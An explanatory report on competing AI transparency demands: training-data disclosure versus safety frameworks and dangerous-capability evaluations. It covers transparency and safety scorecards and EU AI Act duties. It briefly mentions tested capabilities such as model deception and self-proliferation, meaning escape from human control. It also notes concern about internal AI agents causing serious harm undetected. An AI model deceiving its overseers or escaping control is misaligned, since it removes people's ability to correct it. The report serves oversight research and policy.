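# Training-data disclosure and dangerous-capability disclosure: competing demands on AI transparency

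## What the two groups want AI developers to disclose

AI transparency means giving outsiders information about how a company builds, tests and releases its AI models. Its advocates fall roughly into two groups. Harm-focused advocates worry first about harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, privacy loss, unlicensed copying and poor working conditions. They ask mainly for training-data disclosure, in which a developer publishes or files information about the data it used to build a model. Frontier-risk advocates worry first about catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They ask for the developer's safety framework, which is its written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and for the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control.

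Meeting one request does not meet the other. A developer could list every source of its training data without revealing whether the model can help someone build a weapon, or publish a thorough weapons evaluation without telling a novelist whether the company had copied her books.

### How a developer builds and releases a model

A developer first collects data from public web pages, publishers who license it, the company's own users, people hired to produce it, and other AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses these categories to score developers. Provenance means where data came from, who owned it, and how and on what terms the developer got it. Paid workers then write sample answers, label images and rate the model's replies. This work and its conditions are called data labor.

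Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Later rounds use workers' examples and ratings to shape how the model responds. Developers test the model during training and again before they deploy it by putting it into a product, letting other companies' software connect to it, or posting the weights for download. Many release the model with a system card, also called a model card, which reports its tests, limits and safeguards.

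Most items on the harm-focused list, namely the training data, its provenance and the data labor, concern the early stages of development. The remaining item, demographic performance, is how well a system works for different groups of people, such as by sex, race, age or language. Developers measure it during testing, which is also when they evaluate dangerous capabilities. The safety framework applies from training through deployment because it specifies which test results would stop or change the work. Testing is therefore the main stage that both lists cover, but the two groups want different tests of the same model.

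### Where the two lists came from

The harm-focused list dates from 2018, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru helped write all three papers behind it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, a gap that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The paper also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two face datasets that researchers used as benchmarks. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets, like electronic components, come with a sheet describing them. Their creators would answer a long list of questions, including where the data came from, whether the people in it had consented and could withdraw, what licenses applied, how the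 dataset divided by age or gender, and how much crowdworkers earned. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion record of one or two pages for the finished model, with results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and race together.

The frontier-risk list emerged five years later. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding tests for nine dangerous capabilities to the existing tests for gender and racial bias, toxicity and recitation of copyrighted text. The nine included cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied such tests to commitments about training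 and release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks by the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to do the same, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organization that tests what frontier models can do on their own. Four more companies joined later, and by METR's count in a later edition of the report, twelve had published a framework by December 2025.

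Frontier-risk advocates ask for the framework as well as the test results because a result means little without a rule for how the company must respond. Anthropic's first policy, for example, defined a level of danger called "ASL-3". A model would reach it by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by succeeding at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving unaided. Anthropic promised to test for that level every three months and whenever "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the level, with a margin of about sixfold. Anthropic would pause training if a model triggered that warning before the matching security was in place. Readers who have both the framework and the results can check whether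 the company did what it had promised.

Definitions of catastrophic harm vary. Shevlane and colleagues meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic's policy specified thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's frontier law sets a much lower threshold, covering a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The EU AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models (general-purpose models can do many different tasks and be built into many products).

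Both groups are still asking for these disclosures. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in its 2026 statement, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, that "the choice of training data affects many downstream risks", and lists bias, privacy and copyright first. On the frontier-risk side, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out questions that "the public needs more evidence about". They concern how developers use AI internally: what incidents have occurred, whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is speeding up the company's own research. A system card published only at release would come too late to answer many of these questions.

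### Who would use the information

Each item has a different natural reader.

| Item | Who would use it | For what decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A business buying an AI system | Whether the data suit the intended use |
| Provenance | A rights holder, such as an author or artist | Whether to sue, seek payment or offer a license |
| Data labor | A data worker | Whether to take a job, or press for better pay and conditions |
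| Demographic performance | A job applicant whom a hiring tool turned down | Whether to challenge the rejection |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A regulator; an outside safety researcher | Whether to demand more safeguards; whether the tests support the developer's conclusions |
| Safety framework | A regulator or watchdog group | Whether the developer has kept to its own plan |

The argument for disclosing training data is that many kinds of people have reasons to want the information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) lists parents worried about child sexual abuse images in the data behind a chatbot, artists who want to know whether developers pay for their work, and financial advisers with legal duties to their clients. The brief also gives the example of a diagnostic model that was trained only on patients above a certain age and misses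 life-threatening symptoms in younger ones. A hospital that knew the age range could choose another product or restrict the use of this one.

Job applicants are harder to serve. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card "to pursue remedies", and applicants have sued over hiring tools in California. But a hiring tool may run on a general-purpose model that its vendor did not build, and the developer's overall figures for women or older people may not match the results on one employer's applications, so applicants need results for the tool itself. The founding papers give less support to data workers' claims to disclosure. Gebru and colleagues ask what crowdworkers earned but do not include them among the readers they list, who are dataset creators and users, policymakers, consumer advocates, people whose data the set contains and communities that a model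 may affect.

For dangerous-capability evaluations, timing matters as much as content, because results that arrive after a risky training run or a release cannot inform the decision to proceed. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that in a mature system a developer might need approval from a regulator or auditor before a risky training run, and that outsiders should have a minimum period to test a model before release. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized Google in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests.

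Groups outside government already use published safety frameworks to scrutinize developers. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* examines OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and The Midas Project argues that under the company's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made that argument without the published framework. Published frameworks can still be vague, however. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the fuller frameworks of five large developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

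Some readers need items from both lists. CAIDP thinks removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model's misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data unless the developer describes what it trained on. Safety researchers also have reason to ask whether test questions were in the training data, since a model may score well because it has seen the answers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that CAIDP and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence raised this problem alongside personal and copyrighted material.

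The groups also overlap. CAIDP asks for independent evaluation as well as data disclosure. The privacy group EPIC and the Secure AI Project, which works on severe harm from advanced AI, signed the same brief defending California's training-data law. The labels "harm-focused" and "frontier-risk" describe an organization's priorities and are a poor guide to what it would oppose.

### Who gets to see it, and how much

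Developers can disclose information publicly or give it to a regulator in confidence, and the choice determines who can act on it. A confidential filing helps a rights holder, a job applicant or a data worker only if the regulator takes up the matter for them. A government, however, can use details from a bioweapons test that would be dangerous to publish.

According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies at Seoul promised to be publicly transparent about their safety measures, except where this would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The commitments name no outside body to decide when the exceptions apply, which leaves the companies considerable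 discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most providers lacked mechanisms for independent oversight of their safety decisions.

Developers also have legal grounds for resisting publication. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. Publication ends the secrecy, while a confidential filing may preserve it. In the United States, a company can also challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. Under preemption, a higher level of government bars or overrides the laws of a lower one, so a state disclosure rule can be invalidated regardless of its merits.

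How much detail developers should disclose is a separate question from who should see it. California's training-data law requires a "high-level summary" of datasets. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compare this summary to an ingredient label and distinguish it from handing over the datasets themselves. A summary may be enough for a buyer comparing two products, but it will rarely tell a photographer whether a particular picture was used to train the model. She needs something close to the full record, or a way to search it. For dangerous-capability evaluations, the summary might be a sentence reporting that the model stayed below a threshold, while the full record would include the tasks, the methods for drawing out the model's best performance and the raw results. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes STREAM, a standard METR staff contributed to, which sets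 out what companies should share to show that their chemical and biological evaluations are rigorous.

Even a long disclosure document is the developer's own account. Gebru and colleagues said they did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. Checking the account requires access to the data or the model, so some advocates ask for audits in addition to disclosure.

### What would show that a group would trade an item away

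Neither group publishes a list of the disclosures it would give up to get the others, so any claim about their trade-offs has to rest on less direct evidence. How reliable the claim is depends on the kind of evidence used.

In one of the founding papers, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and asked in that case for a minimum, such as how the data divide across relevant factors. They added that a model card need not reveal proprietary training techniques. As early as 2018, then, researchers who insisted on demographic results were willing to accept a less detailed account of the training data. They accepted less because of practical limits, however, and got nothing in exchange.

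Concessions in bargaining are harder to interpret. If a legislator strikes a clause to win votes and the bill's supporters stay with it, they show only that they prefer the weaker bill to no bill. They may still consider the clause important, and some may have had no say in dropping it. A concession is evidence about either group only if the record shows who gave up the item and who pressed them to do so.

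A group's failure to ask for an item is the weakest evidence of its views, because the group may be leaving that item to others. Shevlane and colleagues left out the risks of models that perform important tasks incompetently, but called those risks important and thought existing tests were best suited to them. Anthropic's first scaling policy likewise described the company's work on bias and customer privacy as "complementary" to its commitments on catastrophic risk. The Seoul commitments contain no promise to disclose training data, but developers made those commitments, so the omission is better evidence of what companies were willing to offer than of what frontier-risk advocates care about.

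## Two scorecards of what AI companies disclose

Two scorecards record how much of this information the largest developers already publish. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers items from both groups' lists and gives credit only for disclosure. ("Foundation model" is roughly another term for a general-purpose model.) The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades both what companies disclose and how they manage safety.

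### How companies earn points for transparency

For the 2025 edition of the transparency index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labor and computing power, and 12 of those 34 cover how the company acquired its data. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. The scores describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Newer models have since replaced these flagships.

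Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit. A company must name its five largest sources of licensed data by volume to earn the point for licensed data sources. Only IBM did so, although the press has reported many licensing deals between AI companies and the owners of text and images. A company must test the model's risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out to earn the point for risk evaluation. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. IBM listed seven scores from the ATTAQ test framework, including 0.87 for deception and 0.85 for discrimination (higher is better).

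IBM's answer also shows that a company can earn a point for a disclosure that only loosely matches what either group of advocates wants. It has no heading for cyberattacks or weapons, which frontier-risk advocates would look for first. It gives a single figure for discrimination rather than the group-by-group results that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. None of the 100 indicators is specifically about demographic performance.

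Companies can earn some points without supplying the information. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy it used, but it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that has the figure. The team also generally gives credit when a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the restriction.

Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or publish more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

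### Results for data, labor, capabilities and risks

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest any company has received. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs scored 66. Like IBM, both sell mainly to businesses. Seven better-known developers scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice averaged about 11 points more than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release.

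The scores by topic are more useful for comparing the two lists. The table gives the share of available points that selected companies earned.

| | Data acquisition (12 indicators) | Data properties (5) | Capabilities (4) | Risks (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 40% | 32% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
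| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

"Data properties" covers the size of the dataset, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the company's description would let someone rebuild it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five indicators, which makes this the lowest-scoring topic in the index.

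OpenAI earned three of the five points for risks but only one of the twelve for acquiring data. Anthropic's scores are similar but less extreme, while Google and Meta each earned one point for risks and four for data. With so few indicators under each heading, one extra disclosure can change a company's score a lot, but the figures show that a developer can be fairly open about one subject and disclose almost nothing about the other.

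Data labor had its own heading in 2023 and 2024 but is now covered by three of the twelve data-acquisition indicators. They concern the main sources of newly written human data, the instructions that workers received, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. IBM earned all three points, and OpenAI earned at most one. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none, since they earned no points for data acquisition as a whole. Earlier data-labor scores need some care, because part of the improvement in 2024 came from companies stating that they had used no human labor to create training data, which raised their scores without disclosing what data workers earn.

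The companies gave several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google was more specific, saying that details of its training data would help attackers "poison" the data by planting harmful material where Google would collect it, and that details of computing power and model design could expose trade secrets. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that publishing evidence of risk could increase a company's liability if someone is harmed.

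They nevertheless attribute most of the variation to choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM proves that a commercial developer can disclose this much, but it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small sum in this industry. A company that has spent far more on a model and faces copyright suits over it has more to lose from disclosing as much.

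### Why the average fell in 2025

The averages of 58 and 41 measure different things, so the drop does not by itself show that the industry became less transparent. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the 100 indicators of the first edition. For 2025 the team left only 9 unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier, such as those that now require only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

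The list of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the website of the Stanford center that runs the project, lists the score changes for the nine companies in both editions. These imply an average fall of only five or six points, so most of the 17-point drop comes from the change in companies. The four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22, while the five that left had averaged more than 60.

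Even the smaller fall has more than one cause. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points. The seven companies that wrote reports in both years lost one or two points on average, though IBM gained 31 and Meta lost 29. Isolating the effect of the new indicators would require scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old list. On these figures, the changed indicators could account for some or all of the five or six points, but not for most of the 17.

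Some companies became more secretive, regardless of the average. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and OpenAI said Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power. A year later, each company withheld the information it had previously disclosed.

The 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website. Wan and colleagues expect the data scores to rise in the next edition, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and the team matched its indicators to the official template for that summary.

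### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026, using evidence up to June 3. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports, benchmark results and answers to a 35-question survey. They gave this evidence to seven outside experts, who gave each company a letter grade for each domain in their field. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

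The Future of Life Institute gave no company a grade above C+. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The experts judge the substance of a company's practices, so a company can lose marks by disclosing fully. In the transparency index, a developer earns the point for risk thresholds by publishing them, however weak they are, and seven companies did so. The safety panel read the frameworks and objected to some of their contents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous levels. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. It had published the change, and one reviewer said the retreat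 had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the finding as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

The panel also criticized dangerous-capability evaluations, even at the three companies that lead on risk assessment with a C+. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares how well people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without the model's help. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its own use of the model, and it said the testing finished after some period of broad internal use.

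None of the 37 indicators concerns where training data came from or how data workers are treated. The closest are an indicator for user privacy and a Stanford benchmark that includes some tests of fairness. An omission is weak evidence of what the institute would trade away. The report lists the transparency index among projects that complement its own, which suggests the institute is content to leave data disclosure to others. The institute also says it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence, and most companies publish very little about their data.

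The information-sharing domain is a poor measure of disclosure alone. A company can also gain credit there for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can reject that policy position without withholding any information.

### Comparing the two rankings

Eight companies appear in both scorecards. If openness and good safety practice go together, the two rankings should be similar. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar they are. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The first step in calculating it is to rank the companies on each scorecard and find the difference, *d*, between each company's two ranks.

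| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Rank | Safety score, 2026 | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

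The squared differences add up to 18. With *n* companies and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

Here *n* is 8, so the top of the fraction is 6 × 18 = 108 and the bottom is 8 × 63 = 504. Dividing gives 0.21, and ρ is about 0.79. (Wan and colleagues print a second, slightly lower total for Anthropic and for Meta in parts of their paper, but those totals produce the same ranks.)

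A correlation of 0.79 is high. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. With eight companies, however, the estimate is very imprecise. Even if they were a random sample, the underlying correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or above 0.9. Leaving out DeepSeek alone raises the correlation to 0.93, and leaving out Anthropic alone lowers it to 0.68.

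Most of the agreement comes from the same three companies leading both lists. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.2. Openness about data also contributes little to the three leaders' position. Ranking the eight companies by their data-acquisition scores alone reduces the correlation with the safety grades to about 0.55, mainly because OpenAI falls to sixth.

The comparison also cannot show that transparency makes a company safer. Both scorecards draw heavily on what companies publish, and one of the six safety domains is information sharing, so some agreement between the scores is expected even if transparency has no effect on safety. The comparison leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three companies that disclose the most, because the safety index does not cover them. Including them could strengthen the correlation or eliminate it.

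### Why test results depend on knowing the data

One indicator in the transparency index, train-test overlap, connects the two lists. Train-test overlap is the extent to which a test's questions were already in the model's training data. To earn the point, a developer must measure the overlap for its capability tests and publish the result. Twelve of the 13 companies publish capability results, but none of them, including IBM, adequately discloses the overlap.

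Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If 50 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, then it got only 30 of the 50 new ones right, or 60%. The 80% score would mislead a buyer who wants to use the model on new problems. A reader who sees only that score cannot tell whether 80% or 60% is closer to the model's real ability. Repeating the test does not help, because the same questions are still in the training data.

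Dangerous-capability evaluations have the same weakness, although its effect depends on the test. If the concern is that a model will reveal a step in making a weapon, a high score is still a warning, because memorized text may be as useful to an attacker as an answer the model works out. The problem is greater when a test stands in for a wider skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software, because a model that had read the solutions would seem more dangerous than it is. Overlap between the training data and the test can also make a model seem safer than it is. A model trained on a set of dangerous requests and the refusals testers hope to see may refuse those requests but comply with new ones.

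Frontier-risk advocates therefore need some training-data disclosure to interpret the results they ask for, but they don't need most of the harm-focused list. A developer could measure the overlap itself and publish a figure for each test without naming the publishers it licensed from or saying what it paid its data workers. Testers can also avoid much of the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private, or by running human uplift trials on tasks that are new to the model.

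A developer's own overlap figure would still be hard to check, because at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, earned the point for giving an outside party direct access to their training data. Outsiders also struggle to repeat the tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM does so for its risk tests.

### Do the scores reward paperwork?

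Wan and colleagues accept that effort has a considerable influence on scores in the transparency index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, while the six whose reports the research team compiled averaged 25. AI21 Labs gained 19 points just by responding to its draft score. The researchers also note that almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, copies the format of the sample answers the team had sent out.

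Their main reply is that the reports often contain facts nobody had published before. Someone who wants to know what a model cost to build benefits when a company discloses it, even if the company only wanted a high score. They also suspect that secretive companies are less willing to write reports. To test this, they looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, where writing a report should make no difference. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. A gap remains, but it is smaller than in the full scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

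Whether a company wrote its own report matters most for the training-data side of the index. For 59% of the indicators on data, labor and computing, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of those on the model and its release. Comparisons between Anthropic, which did not write a report, and OpenAI, which did, are therefore less reliable for data than for risks. If anything, they understate how much Anthropic would disclose if it wrote a report. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write one also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

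The safety index has a similar problem. Completing the Future of Life Institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the five companies that returned it are the five with the highest overall scores. They may have answered because they had good practices to describe, or they may have scored well partly because they gave the panel more evidence. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Unlike in the transparency index, readers cannot trace a grade to particular evidence, because the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential and sets no fixed weights.

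Some of the institute's evidence comes from outside the companies, which is its best protection against rewarding them for paperwork. The panel had little to examine on Alibaba Cloud's risk assessment and failed the company in that category, but gave it a C− for current harms after its models did better than expected on outside benchmarks. xAI failed on current harms because of reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children. The overall grades still combine such evidence with governance and disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

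## The EU AI Act: one statute with both kinds of disclosure

Both scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some disclosures from both groups' lists compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, its duties for general-purpose models have applied to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them.

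### Two layers of duties

The lower layer covers every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission's online text of *Article 53* lists four duties for developers of these models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to "downstream" companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers who release a model and its weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

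The upper layer covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this layer if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate models. Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated law, adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

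Systemic risk covers more than the catastrophes that frontier-risk advocates have in mind. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes large-scale harm to "fundamental rights" as well as to public health and safety, so discrimination by a widely used model could qualify, at least in principle.

The table shows the main documents that these duties produce.

| Document | Who must write it | Who may read it |
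|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Developers of all general-purpose models, including open-source ones | Anyone |
| Technical documentation, including a detailed record of the training data | Developers of all general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Detailed account of evaluations, their results and adversarial testing | Developers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
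| Information for downstream companies | Developers of all general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | Companies that plan to build on the model |
| Copyright policy | Developers of all general-purpose models | The Act names no reader; the Commission encourages developers to publish a summary |
| Reports of serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

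The text of the Act mostly supports the reading that the EU has made training data public and kept dangerous capabilities confidential. Article 55 does not require providers to publish anything, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the authorities obtain under either article, including trade secrets. OpenAI's help page on the Act reflects the difference. The company publishes its training summaries there "in accordance with our obligations", and links separately to its system cards, safety framework and safety test results without citing an obligation.

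However, the most detailed record of the training data is also confidential. *Annex XI* of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter, requires the technical documentation to include the provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and its methods for detecting "identifiable biases". The public gets none of this except some general information about sources. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex XII*, developers must tell downstream companies the type and provenance of the data and how they curated it, but need not disclose the number of data points or the methods for detecting bias.

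Harm-focused advocates won a public document, but the law reserves most of the detail for regulators. Frontier-risk advocates won a legal duty to test the most capable models and show regulators the results. Neither article gives outside safety researchers a right to see those results and check them.

### What the public summary contains

The European Commission published the form for the summary in July 2025 and explained its choices in the accompanying *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The form covers data from every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. A developer must publish the completed form by the time the model reaches the EU market. A developer that later trains the model on new data must update the form every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

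The opening part identifies the developer and the model and gives the size of the training data as one of three ranges for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so two datasets in the middle range could differ in size by a factor of 10,000. The developer also gives the date of its latest data and describes the languages covered. It should mention other features, such as demographic make-up, only where that information is relevant and easy to obtain.

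The middle part, on sources, is the longest. How much a developer must reveal depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others | The names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any licenses, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video | Who licensed the data, which works, and for how much |
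| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not yet public |
| Web pages it scraped | The names, purposes and behavior of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top domains | The remaining domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products | How much data it used |
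| Synthetic data (made by AI) | The names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others | How much data it used |
| Anything else, such as data labeled by hired workers | A description in words | Who the workers were, and their pay and conditions |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. For example, a developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name any that supplied more than 300 billion. Since no more than 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of the same total, a developer has to name at most 33 of each kind.

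For scraped pages, the developer ranks the domains (such as "example.com") by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope, but the plainest reading of "top 10%" is a tenth of the number of domains. A large developer that scraped two million domains would then list 200,000. The list would include the big news sites and forums but probably not a photographer's personal website, which would have supplied less content.

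The photographer's site could also be missing because the list covers only pages that the developer or someone acting for it collected. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which counts as a public dataset. If her pages reached the model through the archive, the developer need only name the archive. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list, but this is voluntary.

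The last part covers processing. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the rights holder opts out, and developers must describe how they respected those opt-outs. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The form has no field for material that is legal but dangerous. A developer that filtered out virology papers to make its model less useful for building weapons would not have to say so, although frontier-risk advocates would most want to know this kind of fact about training data.

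No field requires the developer to name individual works. The Commission's reason is that the Act calls for a "summary", which, according to the law's preamble, should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The form also leaves out how well the model performs for different demographic groups. The Commission hopes that downstream companies will use the summary to judge how diverse the data are and to guard against discrimination, but they cannot determine from a description of the data how accurate the finished model is for women or for speakers of Maltese. Data labor appears only as a source of data under "anything else", so a developer can complete the form correctly without revealing what it paid its workers.

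### The argument over "sufficiently detailed"

Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data without defining the phrase, so the required level of detail was decided after the law passed. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets". The AI Office held a public consultation from July to September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. It then took comments on its preliminary approach from 111 participants, including developers, rights holders and researchers.

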